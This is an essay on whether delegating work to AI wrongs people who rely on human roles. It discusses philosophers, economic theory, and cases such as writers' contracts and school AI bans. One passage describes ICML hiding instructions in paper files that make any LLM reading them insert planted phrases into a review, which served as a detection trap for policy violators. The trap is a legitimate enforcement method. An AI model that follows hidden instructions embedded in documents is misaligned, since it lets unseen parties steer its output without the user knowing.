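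Deezer says its detector misses about two in every 1,000 AI-generated tracks and wrongly flags fewer than one in 10,000 human ones. At that rate, it would miss about 180 of the 90,000 AI tracks that arrive each day. But the detector looks for traces that music generators leave in the audio, and its figures cover only fully AI-generated tracks. If a songwriter asks AI for a melody and then records it with her own band, the recording may contain no such traces. Whether it still counts as human music depends on what the listener cares about.

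The translator has a harder problem, because she can't prove from a finished page that she didn't start with a machine's draft. A rival who secretly uses AI can charge the novelist the full human price and finish five books in the time the translator takes to finish one. The novelist may eventually suspect every translator and stop paying extra for human work. Honest translators would then lose the novelist's business, even though the novelist still wanted human translation. Reliable labels could prevent this, but somebody would have to check how the work was done as well as the finished text.

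### Influence without being needed

Workers who keep a role because customers prefer a human have bargaining power only to the extent that customers dislike the alternative. If parents refuse to leave their children with a machine, a strike by childminders will keep those parents at home as it would today, but it will achieve little if they would put up with a machine for a week. We can't tell from Friis and Riley's repugnance scores which is true, because nobody in the survey had to go without childcare.

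This power is also mostly over customers. The soldiers who could refuse to clear a street had power over the president because he needed them. If a popular violinist cancels a concert, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies would lose very little. Childminders might have more power over the government, as long as the parents who depend on them still do work it needs. If machines have replaced those parents at work, a childminders' strike will inconvenience only the families.

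Some people in these roles, such as priests and popular singers, can also influence politics by changing what large numbers of people believe, even if they have no work to withhold. This depends on their audience having some power of its own, such as votes that officials still respect. Few people have this kind of influence. Most therapists and chess players are unknown outside their own circle, and a government could ignore them without anyone else noticing.

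## Whether losing a role to other people's choices gives anyone a claim

The translator lost her position because most of her clients didn't particularly want a human. Losing it mattered to her, but that doesn't mean anybody owes her anything. People often lose things through others' free choices, as when a close friend moves to another city, and usually nobody has to make it up to them.

Steven Wall, the philosopher who wrote *Autonomy and Options*, distinguishes an interest from a *claim*. A person has a claim to something only if their interest in it is important enough to justify imposing duties on other people, whose own interests also count. The case for saying that people in the translator's position have a claim runs as follows:

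1. People have a weighty interest in having relied-on roles open to them.
2. When enough other people delegate, some of these roles close.
3. What remains doesn't make up for the loss.
4. It is fair to ask people who delegate to bear some of the cost of keeping these roles open.
5. So coordinated restraint, in which people agree or the law requires them to delegate less than they would separately choose, can be justified.

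The evidence already given supports the second premise, at least for some roles. The conclusion is only that restraint can be justified, and it depends on restraint working. If clients in one country held back from delegating to AI while their foreign competitors didn't, those clients might go out of business, and the translator would lose the work anyway.

### Whether anything makes up for a lost role

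The first and third premises are easy to support separately but harder to support together. Nearly everyone has an interest in being useful to somebody, and for many people it is an important one. But many roles can satisfy it. If the translator becomes a teacher whose pupils depend on her, she has replaced much of what she lost.

Her interest in translation itself is harder to replace, especially at fifty. But because that interest is so specific, other people have less reason to accept duties to protect it. For example, a man who has devoted his life to making sundials may have nothing else he wants to do, but his neighbours still have no duty to buy them.

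The argument from these two premises is much stronger if AI replaces people in most occupations than if it replaces them in only one. If AI takes over translation alone, a twenty-year-old who loves languages can still teach them or become a tour guide. But if it also takes over teaching, guiding and most other work she could do, her general interest in being of use is at risk, and she has nowhere else to satisfy it.

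The first premise also needs an exception for roles that were never worth having. Raz held that autonomy is valuable only when people use it to pursue something good, so a public executioner would lose no valuable autonomy when the executions stopped. Wall and a later chapter, *Revisiting Raz on Autonomy*, both find this too strong. Wall thinks a person can have a real interest in an option that involves wronging others, but no claim to it, so on his view, as on Raz's, nobody owes the executioner his job.

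### Why economists discount price effects

The most common objection to the fourth premise is that the translator has simply lost out to competition. Economists make this objection precise by distinguishing an *external cost*, such as factory smoke that dirties a neighbour's laundry, from a *price effect*, which reaches other people only by changing what they pay or earn.

Suppose some clients switch to AI, and the price of having a human translate a contract falls from $100 to $90. If translators still do 500 contracts a year, they lose $5,000 and their remaining clients save $5,000. The price change moves money from one group to the other without destroying anything. By contrast, when smoke forces a laundry to spend $5,000 rewashing sheets, nobody receives a matching $5,000 benefit.

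Some translators will also turn down work at the lower price. But a translator who would do a contract for $100 but not for $90 was gaining less than $10 from it, so she loses little by stopping. Economists can ignore these losses if the price change is small enough.

This reasoning assumes that markets are competitive and complete. In a competitive market, nobody can move prices alone. In complete markets, people can trade everything they care about, including insurance against every risk. Under these conditions the outcome is efficient, meaning no change could make one person better off without making someone else worse off.

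The theory can even allow for the translator's love of her work. If doing a contract is worth $20 to her on top of the fee, she can offer to do it for $70 instead of $90. If her clients still prefer a $5 machine translation, the extra quality of hers must be worth less than $65 to them, so they would lose more by staying with her than she loses when they leave.

An efficient outcome can still be unfair. The calculation treats a dollar that the translator needs for rent as equal to a dollar that makes little difference to a large firm. Her discount depends on both how much she loves the work and how little pay she can live on, so a rich translator could keep her role by charging almost nothing.

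### When price effects do more than move money

Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986) showed in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets* that the efficiency argument fails when markets are incomplete or people lack information, which they say is true of practically every economy.

Their test is to imagine that a government introduces a small tax, compensates everyone so that nobody is worse off, and checks whether it has money left over. If it has, it could have made everyone better off, so the original outcome was inefficient. Starting from no tax, the money left over per unit of tax is

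dR/dt = Π − B.

Π is the change in firms' profits, and B is the change in what households must spend to stay as well off as before. Both count only effects that come through conditions people can't choose individually, such as pollution or the average quality of goods on sale. The direct effects of price changes cancel out because the amount bought equals the amount sold, so one side gains what the other loses. If there are no such conditions, the result is zero and the tax achieves nothing. But when information is imperfect, a price change can alter these conditions, and then its effects no longer cancel out.

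Suppose a market has 60 careful translators, whose contracts are worth $100 each to a client, and 40 careless ones, whose contracts are worth $50. Clients can't tell them apart, so a contract is worth $80 to them on average. If AI pushes prices down and 30 of the careful translators leave for better offers elsewhere, the average falls to about $71. The remaining clients pay less, but they also lose about $9 of quality per contract, and nobody else gains that value. In the simplest model of such a market, Greenwald and Stiglitz find that any small tax that raises average quality is beneficial.

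Missing insurance causes a similar problem. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982) point out in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete* that people can't insure their earning abilities. Someone who starts training as a translator can't buy a policy that pays out if machines take over the work.

In one example, two groups produce different goods and trade them. There are two equally likely states of the world, and each group is more productive in a different one. Since nobody can buy insurance, people protect themselves by producing more in their bad state than would be best for everyone. Each person's expected well-being is 1.2091 on the model's scale, but it would be 1.2106 if everyone took a little more risk. No individual can bring about this gain, because it depends on a change in prices that only many people acting together can cause.

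The gain is only about 0.1%, and in a second example everyone does better by taking less risk. So we can't tell from the result whether people delegate too much or too little. Lee and Zeckhauser note that the problem disappears when everyone faces the same opportunities and risks. That exception doesn't cover delegation to AI, which costs translators money and saves their clients money.

These results show that attributing a loss to competition doesn't settle whether anyone has a claim, but they give less support to the fourth premise. Greenwald and Stiglitz accept that their simple policy rules would not hold in a model with several market failures at once, and they don't consider the politics of choosing a tax. The remedies for the failures they describe, such as insurance or better information about quality, also might not bring the translator's clients back.

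### Mill on disappointed competitors

John Stuart Mill gave the moral version of the competition objection in *On Liberty* (1859). He thought society could restrict what a person does only because it harms others, but that such harm was not always enough. His examples included people who win a competitive examination or succeed in an overcrowded profession, and so benefit from others' wasted effort. Mill wrote that society recognises "no rights, either legal or moral" in the losers to be spared this kind of suffering, and should intervene only against fraud, treachery or force. On this view, a translator who loses work to a rival is wronged if the rival secretly sells AI translations as her own work, but not if the rival uses AI openly.

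Mill's reason is that people in general do better if they pursue their aims even when this will disappoint others. This is often true, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, where everyone ends up worse off because each person pursues their own aims.

Mill also left more room for regulation than his remark about competitors suggests. He blamed many such conflicts of interest on "bad social institutions", though he thought some would arise under any institutions. He considered trade a social act that society may in principle regulate, and he opposed most restrictions on it because they fail to achieve their purpose, not because sellers have a right to be left alone. This objection would not apply to a restriction on delegation that kept a valuable role open without imposing unreasonable burdens.

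But Mill objected more strongly to rules that make a product impossible or difficult to get, which he thought violated the buyer's liberty. A ban on AI translation would be such a rule. It would wrong a client with a letter to translate, rather than the company that made the AI.

### Losing a customer and losing a practice

In Mill's examples, someone else gets what the loser wanted. A candidate who fails an examination loses the post to another candidate but can usually try again. When people stop using human translators altogether, no translator gets the work, and none can compete for it later.

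Mill's view can still apply when a practice has vanished, because the end of a practice isn't enough to give anyone a claim. Switchboard operators had no next round either, and few people think the public should have kept placing calls through them.

A better reason for treating the two losses differently is that other people lose something when a practice ends. If a client leaves one translator for another, the remaining clients can carry on as before. If most clients leave for AI, those who still want a human may not find one, just as Ithaca's residents could not get a train in a snowstorm after passenger service ended. This is a negative externality, because nobody gains the reliability or skill that these users lose.

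The economic case for restraint therefore depends more on the people who want to rely on translators than on the translators themselves. A hospital that needs an interpreter when its software fails has a strong case, but a translator whose work nobody will ever need again has a weak one. The translator's complaint gains support when people who want to rely on translators share it.

### A patient who prefers the machine

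Delegation to AI harms people who want to be relied on, but limiting delegation harms people who want to delegate. In *The Problem of Social Cost*, the economist Ronald Coase (1960) describes a similar conflict, in which a confectioner's noisy machines disturbed the doctor next door. Silencing the machines would help the doctor but harm the confectioner. Coase criticised the habit of asking only how to stop one party from harming another. He concluded that the aim should be "to avoid the more serious harm", whoever seems to be causing it.

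Suppose that, among patients who have had headaches for a month, the AI makes the right diagnosis 90 times in 100 and the village doctor 80 times. A rule that sent 1,000 such patients a year to the doctor alone would lead to 100 more wrong diagnoses than using the AI would. If five of these errors caused permanent injury, the village would be accepting five such injuries a year to preserve the doctor's role.

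The doctor's interest can't justify that, and it isn't clear that the rule would even serve that interest. He wants to be needed partly because he wants to make people better, and under this rule he would have patients but would make some of them worse.

The answer is less obvious if the AI and the doctor are equally accurate but the doctor costs $30 more. A well-off patient would lose little by paying the difference, but a poor patient might go without a diagnosis. Mill wrote of taxes on alcohol that "every increase of cost is a prohibition" for people who can't afford the higher price. Whether it is fair to ask delegators to pay more depends on which of them would have to pay.

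The village could also use both the doctor and the AI. Coase stressed examining such problems at the margin as well as in total. If the AI is better in 300 of the 1,000 cases and no better in the other 700, the village could leave those 700 to the doctor without harming anyone's health, provided somebody could tell the two kinds of case apart in advance. Alternatively, a patient could get the AI's diagnosis and have the doctor examine her and discuss it. That would take more of her time but wouldn't make the diagnosis less accurate.

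Coase also showed that if bargaining cost nothing, the outcome would be the same whichever side the law favoured. In his example, a rancher's third steer would destroy $3 worth of a neighbour's crops. If the rancher is liable, the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will pay him up to $3 not to keep it, so keeping it still costs him $3 and he makes the same decision.

Suppose a visit is worth $20 to the doctor on top of his fee, and going straight to the AI is worth $50 to the patient. If she is free to leave, he can offer her up to $20 to stay, and she will refuse. If he has a right to see her first, she can pay him $35 to give it up. She uses the AI in both cases, so the law affects only who pays. But if the doctor needs 600 patients to keep his clinic open, he can't realistically negotiate with all of them. A rule then has to settle whether patients can go straight to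 the AI, and whoever writes it also has to decide who should pay.

The village doctor's claim against his patients is weaker in one way than the neighbour's claim against the confectioner. The neighbour wanted relief from a nuisance, and would have been better off if the confectioner had never existed. The doctor is asking his patients for a benefit, since without them he would have had no role at all. People generally need a stronger reason to demand a benefit than to demand that a nuisance stop. The doctor has such a reason if his patients benefit from his staying in practice, for example because they expect him to treat them when the AI is unavailable. He would then be asking them to help sustain a service they use.

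### Raz's duty to provide options

Even if the translator can't demand anything from her clients, she might be able to demand something from her government. Burra notes in *Another Look at the Revisionist Challenge to Liberty* that Raz based political freedom on the value of personal autonomy, which governments may sometimes have a duty to promote. Floyd writes in *Raz on practical reason and political morality* (2016) that Raz thought people's autonomy gives rise to three duties: to tolerate other people's ways of life, to help people develop the abilities they need to run their own lives, and to provide everyone with an adequate range of options.

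An adequate range of options needn't include any particular one. A town with good jobs in teaching, nursing and carpentry might offer enough choice without any in translation. Floyd notes that Raz accepted that the duty could even lead to the disappearance of a cherished form of an activity. Raz also argued against a right to autonomy. In *Right‐Based Moralities* (1986), a chapter of *The Morality of Freedom*, he argues that autonomy requires collective goods, and that some fundamental moral duties don't derive from anyone's rights. On this view, a government can have a duty to keep a good range of roles open without the translator having a right to her role.

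It is hard to say what range of options would be adequate. Raz suggested that people need options that let them exercise the capacities they have an innate drive to exercise, such as moving around, using their senses and imagination, feeling affection and occupying their minds. Wall objects that the Old Order Amish community provides all of this but seems to offer too little choice for an autonomous life. A society in which everyone had friends and absorbing hobbies but nobody was needed might also pass Raz's test easily. Raz's list would support the argument for restraint only if it included something like a drive to be useful to others.

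Floyd objects instead that reasonable people won't carry out this duty. Raz believed that many pairs of valuable things are *incommensurable*, meaning that neither is better and they aren't equal. Reason therefore often leaves people free to follow their own tastes and goals. An opera lover isn't unreasonable if she doesn't want to support a minority art form she finds dull. Since most people feel this way about most minority practices, they will probably vote for less support than Raz thinks they owe. Floyd concludes that people who are reasonable by Raz's standards will also tend to be immoral by them.

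The translator's clients are also voters, and those who see no reason to hire her may see no reason to pay taxes that would keep her in work. This is a serious practical problem. It could also be a flaw in Raz's philosophy without being a reason to reject the duty, since people often fail to do what they ought to do.

Wall thinks that aiming for an adequate range of options is too modest. If a person already has enough options, and we could easily add one that they would love, concern for their autonomy gives us a reason to add it. He proposes that each person should have the best range compatible with other people's fair claims. Even then, some people would lack options they need. Keeping old ways of life going can conflict with making room for new ones, and Wall suspects that no range of options in a modern society would be adequate for everybody.

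Wall therefore asks a society to be candid about whose interests it puts first, as well as to balance them. A society may be right to let family farms fail for the sake of cheaper food, but it should admit that it has put economic interests ahead of some people's autonomy. It shouldn't tell the farmer that he still has everything he needs to live on his own terms. In some cases, Wall adds, it may have to give up some efficiency for people like the farmer.

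Wall's view also helps explain why the translator's loss matters even though nobody set out to harm her. He argues that losing an option through a stranger's wrongful interference is only slightly worse for a person's autonomy than losing it through a natural event. If so, losing a role through her clients' innocent choices can be almost as bad for her autonomy as losing it through wrongdoing. She can't complain that her clients mistreated her, but that doesn't weaken her interest in having the role.

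### Rights to what other people do

A right to keep a role one relies on would be unusual because it would require other people to take part. Denise Réaume argued that individuals can't have rights to participatory goods, such as friendship or a shared culture, because others would then have a duty to join in, and one person's interest is not enough to justify that duty. Some of these goods also lose their value if people take part unwillingly. Réaume thought that only groups could have such rights, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that she meant rights against outsiders. A linguistic minority might have a right to arrangements that let it keep using its language, but not a right to force its own members to speak it.

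Morauta replies that individuals can have two kinds of right to a participatory good. An *actualization right* is a right to have the activity take place, so it imposes a duty on others to join in. Morauta's example is a tired trumpeter who plays an improvised session with his jazz trio only because he promised to. The music is as good as ever, and the other two players could have had a right to his participation. A *conditional right* is a right to take part if enough other people choose to. The right to marry is an example, since it doesn't oblige anyone to marry you.

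The translator already has a conditional right, because she may translate for anyone who wants to hire her. Individual settings protect only this right. She has no actualization right, because her clients never promised to keep sending her contracts. If one of them had signed a two-year agreement, she would have a right to two years of work, but that right would come from the agreement rather than from her need for a role.

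Marmor describes some rights that fall between these two. He rejects a right to a common good, such as a flourishing culture, because it would require other people to value certain things, and a liberal society shouldn't impose that duty. But once a common good exists, people may have a right not to be excluded from it, or a right to a fair share. Cultural minorities may also have a right to the material conditions they need to keep their culture going. Similarly, Marmor thinks nobody has a right to political power as such, but where it exists, people can have a right to an equal share.

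Marmor's objection to imposing values is weaker for roles that other people rely on, because clients can rely on a translator without valuing human translation. For example, a court that must use a human interpreter can depend on her accuracy even if the judge would have preferred software. It is harder to meet his other condition, that a distinct minority must still practise a culture for anyone to have a right to it. Without such a minority, he thinks, a right to Yiddish culture would be a right to the culture itself. Similarly, people may have a claim to fair access to translation while it is still a profession, but not a claim that somebody revive it.

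The number of people affected also matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a city with dangerous traffic. One pedestrian's interest in safety is too small to oblige the city to build a network of walkways, but the interests of all the pedestrians together may be enough, even if every driver obeys the law. Similarly, one translator's wish to be needed couldn't justify a rule for a whole country, but it could count alongside the interests of other translators, students who hope to join them and clients who want a human. Morauta likewise argues that other people's interests can help to justify an individual's right. For example, a parent's right to support in caring for a disabled child rests partly on the child's interests.

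### Whether anyone can demand to be needed

Even if all these interests count, there is something objectionable about demanding to be needed. A doctor who insists that patients rely on him is asking them to leave their illness untreated until he can treat it, so that his own life has a purpose. The demand may also fail to give him that purpose. If patients come only because the law forbids them to go elsewhere, he may feel no more useful than the translator whose clients secretly threw her work away.

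The objection succeeds against a claim to particular people's business, but it is less effective against a claim to fair rules for a practice that many people share. A candidate for mayor can't demand anyone's vote, but she can demand that the town hold an election, count the votes honestly and let her stand, even though she may lose. Likewise, the translator could accept that every client is free to leave and still object to the rules under which they choose. She might complain that AI companies don't have to pay for mistakes that would ruin her if she made them, or that no agency has a reason to train her successors.

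The claim is worth less than a guaranteed role, and a critic could object that it is worth very little, since fair rules might still leave her with no clients. But it still has some value, because some rules would be hard to justify to the people who lose most under them, particularly if a different rule would help them a lot and burden others only slightly.

In the worked example, 20 people cared more than the other 80 about relying on humans. If the whole town had held back from delegating to AI, each of the 20 would have gained 5 points and each of the 80 would have lost 1. Whether the 20 can fairly ask for this depends on what that lost point represents. They could reasonably ask the 80 to give up a slightly cheaper translation of a restaurant menu, but not a correct diagnosis.

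The 20 people would have a stronger claim to rules that let them keep their own practitioners, which would serve them just as well without burdening the other 80. Such rules wouldn't satisfy a practitioner who wanted the whole town to need her, but 20 people would need her.

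## Norms and institutions that could keep roles open

John Stuart Mill thought that disappointed competitors had no claim, but that workers might need a law to get something they all wanted. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he supposed that factory workers would be better off working nine hours a day instead of ten, for the same or nearly the same pay. But a man who left after nine hours while the others stayed for ten would lose a tenth of his wages, or his job.

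An informal agreement to work shorter hours might not hold. Suppose a worker earns 90 pence for ten hours, or 9 pence an hour. If everyone cuts back to nine hours and still earns 90 pence, the rate rises to 10 pence an hour, and anyone who works a tenth hour earns 100 pence. Mill would have liked short hours to become the custom, with people free to work longer if they chose. But he expected so many to take the extra money that the custom would collapse, and "what some did from choice, others would soon be obliged to do from necessity". The workers might then be able to secure shorter hours only through a law that bound them all. Mill offered this as an illustration and didn't recommend such a law at the time. He also assumed that factories wouldn't lose their markets because of the shorter hours.

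### Matching the remedy to the problem

Mill's workers need enforcement because they face a prisoner's dilemma, but people in an assurance game need less. In the worked example with a = 3, a pledge that took effect once 84 of the 100 townspeople had signed would be enough. Nobody would risk being the only person still paying for a human, and nobody would gain by breaking the pledge later.

With a = 5, each signer would gain by breaking the agreement, so the town would need a penalty. Delegating gains a person 7 points when nobody else relies on a human, but the penalty can be much smaller. A penalty of 3 points turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. Delegating is still the better choice when few people hold back, but once more than two thirds do, holding back is everyone's best choice. A moderate penalty therefore works if a pledge or a starting date gets people to switch together.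 People also have to expect to be penalized, so if the town catches one violation in ten, the penalty has to be 30 points to have the same effect.

With a = 9, a rule for the whole town would make most people worse off. The 20 who care more about human practitioners need a space of their own, or compensation. New South Wales chose compensation after it legalised ride-hailing services such as Uber. From 2018, the Australian state charged a levy of a dollar a trip to fund payments to taxi licence holders. Passengers therefore shared the cost of the change, but many drivers rented their licences, and the licence payments went to the holders instead. Money from a levy like this, or from a tax on automated tasks, also can't replace being relied on.

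It is often hard to tell whether people are in an assurance game or a prisoner's dilemma. One could ask them whether they would prefer that nobody delegated, and whether they would delegate if nobody else did. People who would prefer that nobody delegated are in a prisoner's dilemma if they would still delegate when nobody else did, and in an assurance game if they would not.

### Pledges and labels

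American parents already use a conditional pledge for smartphones. Families who sign Wait Until 8th promise not to give a child a smartphone until at least eighth grade, but the promise takes effect only when ten families from the same grade at the same school have signed. The families enforce it themselves. Tens of thousands have signed, which shows that parents will make such a promise but not that they keep it. The pledge can also fail because fewer than ten families sign, or because ten are too few in a grade of 200 children.

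The translator's clients could make a similar promise. Each could offer her a fixed amount of work a year if five others did the same. Each would then pay every year to keep her available for contracts too important to leave to a machine.

The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, offers a label called Human Authored that makes a commitment to human writing visible to strangers. According to the Guild's *Human Authored FAQ*, a book qualifies if people wrote all of its text, apart from trivial amounts such as spell-checker corrections. Translations need their own certificate, so a novelist who wants a human translator could ask for the translation to be certified.

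To certify a book, authors have to prove their identity and sign a legal agreement, and nonmembers pay $10 a title. Readers can look up certified books in a public database. The Guild doesn't check the text, because it knows of no reliable test for AI-generated writing. Instead, it relies on monitoring, readers' reports of misuse, and its power to sue people who use the mark dishonestly.

The Authors Guild tested the label with its members for a year, then opened it in 2026 to anyone with a book published in the United States. The Guild said members had put the label on thousands of books. AI CERTs, a vendor of AI certifications, reports about 3,000 members and 5,000 titles. These numbers suggest that authors want the label, but they don't show whether it helps sell books.

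The label can fail if cheating pays. Suppose the label would earn a dishonest author an extra $2,000, and the Guild catches one cheat in fifty. Cheating is then worthwhile unless getting caught costs more than $100,000. A well-known novelist might lose that much in reputation alone, but a first-time author probably wouldn't.

Buyers may also misunderstand what the label covers, since it doesn't show whether AI helped come up with the story. The Guild's announcement allows authors to use AI for brainstorming and outlining, as long as people write the text. The FAQ is stricter. It allows such use only at a very high level and treats AI-developed characters and plots as contrary to the spirit of the scheme.

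### A conference with two rules

People who disagree about AI can sometimes work under different rules in the same institution. The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) relies on researchers to review one another's papers. In *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2025) noted that some researchers saw large language models (LLMs) as a chance to improve reviewing and others saw them as a grave danger to academia, so the conference created two policies on LLM use in reviews.

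ICML's Policy A banned reviewers from using LLMs. Policy B let them use LLMs to understand a paper and polish a review, but not to suggest the review's main points or write it. The organisers considered the preferences of both reviewers and authors, and assigned Policy A only to reviewers who had chosen it or said either policy was acceptable.

To enforce Policy A, the organisers hid an instruction in each paper's file for LLMs to include two particular phrases in the review. An LLM would read the instruction, but a person reading the paper wouldn't see it. The organisers drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use the same pair by chance. Someone then checked each suspect review by hand.

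Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) reported in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the trap caught 506 reviewers, who had used LLMs in 795 reviews after agreeing not to. The organisers deleted these reviews. Some of the reviewers had agreed to review as part of submitting their own papers. Under ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a reviewer who breaks the LLM policy can have all of their submissions rejected, regardless of merit. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because of violations by 398 of these reviewers.

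This is good evidence that an institution can enforce a rule against AI when it controls something people want. It is also evidence that people who choose a rule may still break it. The 795 reviews made up about 1% of the conference's total, but that total includes Policy B reviews, so the rate under Policy A must have been higher. The trap mainly caught people who gave the file to an LLM and pasted in the result. Word of the method had spread early in the review period, and a careful cheat could delete the phrases. The true number of violations is probably larger, though nobody knows by how much.

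Only 51 of the 506 reviewers used an LLM in more than half of their reviews, as far as the organisers could detect. Many of the others may have meant to keep their promise but run short of time on a paper or two.

Policy B is harder to enforce than a complete ban because it permits some uses of LLMs. *AI's Latest Casualty*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that an author can't tell whether a Policy B reviewer used an LLM to improve the style or to write the whole review. A complete ban is cruder, but one pair of planted phrases is enough to show that a reviewer broke it.

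### Communities with shared rules

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick imagined people choosing the rules for their whole lives, and argued that people differ too much for any single community to be best for everybody. His utopia is therefore a framework in which people can found communities with any rules, however strict, provided that members can leave and that no community imposes itself on others. Under this framework, a group could ban AI translation among its own members without asking anyone else to give it up.

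The framework offers less to someone who wants to be needed. In the thought experiment behind it, anyone can create a world and fill it with people, but those people can leave to create worlds of their own. If the translator created a world in which everyone had to bring her their contracts, they would leave for one without that requirement, unless hers gave them something they valued more. Such a community lasts only if the people who have to rely on others want it too.

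The Old Order Amish, a Christian group in North America, live in communities of this kind. Each congregation, usually a few dozen families, has its own rules, which its members reaffirm twice a year. When they consider a new technology, they ask whether it is useful and how it would affect their life together. Many congregations forbid telephones in the home but let several families share one in a shed, and let members ride in cars but not own them. The Amish also generally avoid commercial insurance, so a family whose barn burns down needs its neighbours' help to rebuild. The congregation enforces the rules, and a baptised member who persists in breaking them can be shunned.

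These rules haven't driven people away. The Young Center at Elizabethtown College, which tracks the Amish population, put it at about 400,000 in 2024, more than double the 2000 figure. Large families account for most of the growth, but researchers also estimate that about 85% of children join the church as adults.

Some Amish people may stay in their communities because leaving is hard. Those who leave after baptism can lose their family's company, and Amish children usually finish school after eighth grade, which the US Supreme Court allowed in 1972. Nozick recognised that children were a difficulty for his framework and thought they must somehow learn about the alternatives.

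Amish communities share a faith and live close together, which makes it easier to agree on rules and to notice when someone breaks them. A dozen firms that share only a translator are unlikely to shun one that switches to translation software.

### The screenwriters' contract

Workers who don't share a way of life can still bargain together. The Writers Guild of America (WGA), the union of American film and television writers, won terms on AI after its 2023 strike and has kept them in a contract that runs until May 2030. The WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*, a guide for its members, explains that a company can't count AI as a writer or make a writer use it. The company must also tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material. Writers may choose to use AI if the company consents.

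Under one term of the contract, whoever takes on an AI script counts as its first writer, which removes much of the reason to automate first drafts. Suppose a company pays $100,000 for a new screenplay and $40,000 for a rewrite. Without this term, it could have AI write a script and pay someone $40,000 to fix it, much as some of the translator's clients pay her a lower fee to check a machine's draft. With the term, the company has to pay that person $100,000.

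The union enforces these terms, if necessary by taking a company to arbitration. According to the Authors Guild's *WGA Agreement Introduces Key Protections for TV and Film Writers Against AI*, the 2023 deal requires each company to meet the union at least twice a year, on request, to discuss how it uses AI. The 2026 contract also requires companies to notify the union if they license writers' work to train a commercial AI system.

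WGA members approved the new contract by 4,282 votes to 456 (WGA, 2026). But they were voting on the whole deal, in which health insurance was a central issue, so the result is weak evidence of support for the AI terms. In its summary of the contract, the WGA says that a contraction of the industry has reduced the number of jobs, but it doesn't attribute this to AI. The AI terms protect the pay and credit of writers who get hired, but they can't prevent such losses, because a company can still make fewer programmes or make them where the contract doesn't apply. Companies may also hire half as many writers if those who choose to use AI work twice as fast.

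The contract also requires companies to employ two writers during production of some series, in addition to the showrunner, who is in charge of the series. The 2026 deal extends this rule to more series. This should also help train writers, who can learn how a series gets made by being there. The companies also pay for a showrunner training programme, and because the agreement covers the industry, rivals who might hire the trainees share the cost.

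Freelance translators may not be able to copy this, because competition law in many countries treats independent sellers who agree on prices as a cartel, even if each has much less bargaining power than their clients.

### School limits in New York and Los Angeles

Public authorities can impose a common rule without waiting for everyone to agree. In September 2026, the two largest US school districts imposed such rules on students' use of AI.

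New York City's moratorium bars nearly 600,000 children, two thirds of the city's public school students, from using generative AI at school for one school year, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani and Chancellor Samuels Put Students First* (2026). It covers classes for two-year-olds through eighth grade, when students are about 14. Companion chatbots are banned at every age.

Up to 50,000 high school students can take part in five supervised pilots. In one, an AI coaches them through maths problems for at most 20 minutes a week. The city makes exceptions for assistive technology for disabled students, for multilingual learners and for career courses such as computer science.

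Teachers can still use AI to plan lessons, but Taitt reported in *No AI until high school* that the policy would keep them from using it to grade work, monitor behaviour, counsel students in crisis or write special education plans. The rules therefore protect some of the teacher's judgement as well as limiting what students delegate.

Los Angeles announced its own one-year moratorium the same day. It covers all of the district's estimated 378,000 students, but only on the district's devices (Mills Rodrigo, *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums*, 2026). Software blocks the tools on students' laptops and tablets, and the decision surprised the school board and parents (LAist, *LAUSD students barred from AI use*, 2026).

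New York had first proposed, in a draft policy in March, to leave most decisions about students' use of AI to each teacher, but the city shelved the draft after parents protested. Many of the parents whom Bursztyn and colleagues studied also preferred a general ban.

The early evidence is about compliance rather than learning. Just before term began, Gould (2026) reported in *NYC students face AI ban in new school year* that schools had to remove AI from the software students use and make sure students followed the rules on homework. A month later, in *AI wary NYC students say the tech is still sneaking into classrooms* (Gould, 2026), students said that staff were using AI for slideshows, quizzes, posters and emails. This seems to have been within the rules, but some students thought that if they couldn't use AI, their teachers shouldn't either. The high school pilots had not yet started.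 A panel that includes students, parents and teachers will assess the policy and recommend what to do in later years.

The students' complaint has some merit. If a teacher hands out a quiz that she hasn't read closely, her students are relying on her less than they think. But a teacher who saves an hour on slides could spend it talking to her students.

The most obvious weakness is that the limits apply only at school. Ross (2026) notes in *What Do the NYC and LAUSD AI Moratoriums Mean* that students can still use chatbots on their own devices at home. A student who does this for graded homework may get ahead of one who doesn't, so the pressure to delegate remains. Schools could reduce it by basing more of the grade on work done in class. The moratorium might also reduce home use directly. Parents' answers to Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that many would hold back if they believed other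 families were doing the same.

These limits may not last. Both districts blocked ChatGPT in the winter of 2022–23, and within months their leaders were considering how to use it. Parents and teachers have organised since then, which will make another reversal harder.

### Laws that keep cash usable

Cash is an older example of an option that other people's choices can remove. A shop that takes cash has to keep change in the till, count the money, guard it and carry it to a bank. Suppose this costs $20 a day. If 400 of the shop's 1,000 daily customers pay in cash, the cost is 5 cents for each of them. If only 20 do, it is $1 each, and the owner may stop accepting cash. Banks also have less reason to keep branches and cash machines open, so cash becomes harder to get.

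This matters most to people who can't easily switch from cash. About 4% of US households had no bank account in 2023, according to the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. Other people use cash because they want privacy or find it easier to budget with.

US federal law lets private businesses refuse cash, but some states and cities don't. Massachusetts has required shops to accept it since 1978, and Philadelphia and New Jersey passed similar laws in 2019. New York City's law took effect in November 2020. A shop there that refuses cash, or charges cash customers more, can face a penalty of up to $1,000 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for later ones. It may turn away notes larger than $20, and it can refuse cash if it has a machine that loads cash onto a prepaid card without charging a fee. The city's consumer protection department enforces the law, aided by customer complaints.

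Some companies dropped their cashless policies as these laws spread. In 2019, the salad chain Sweetgreen said it would take cash again, and Amazon began accepting cash at its checkout-free shops. Both had also faced public criticism, so the laws may not have been the only reason.

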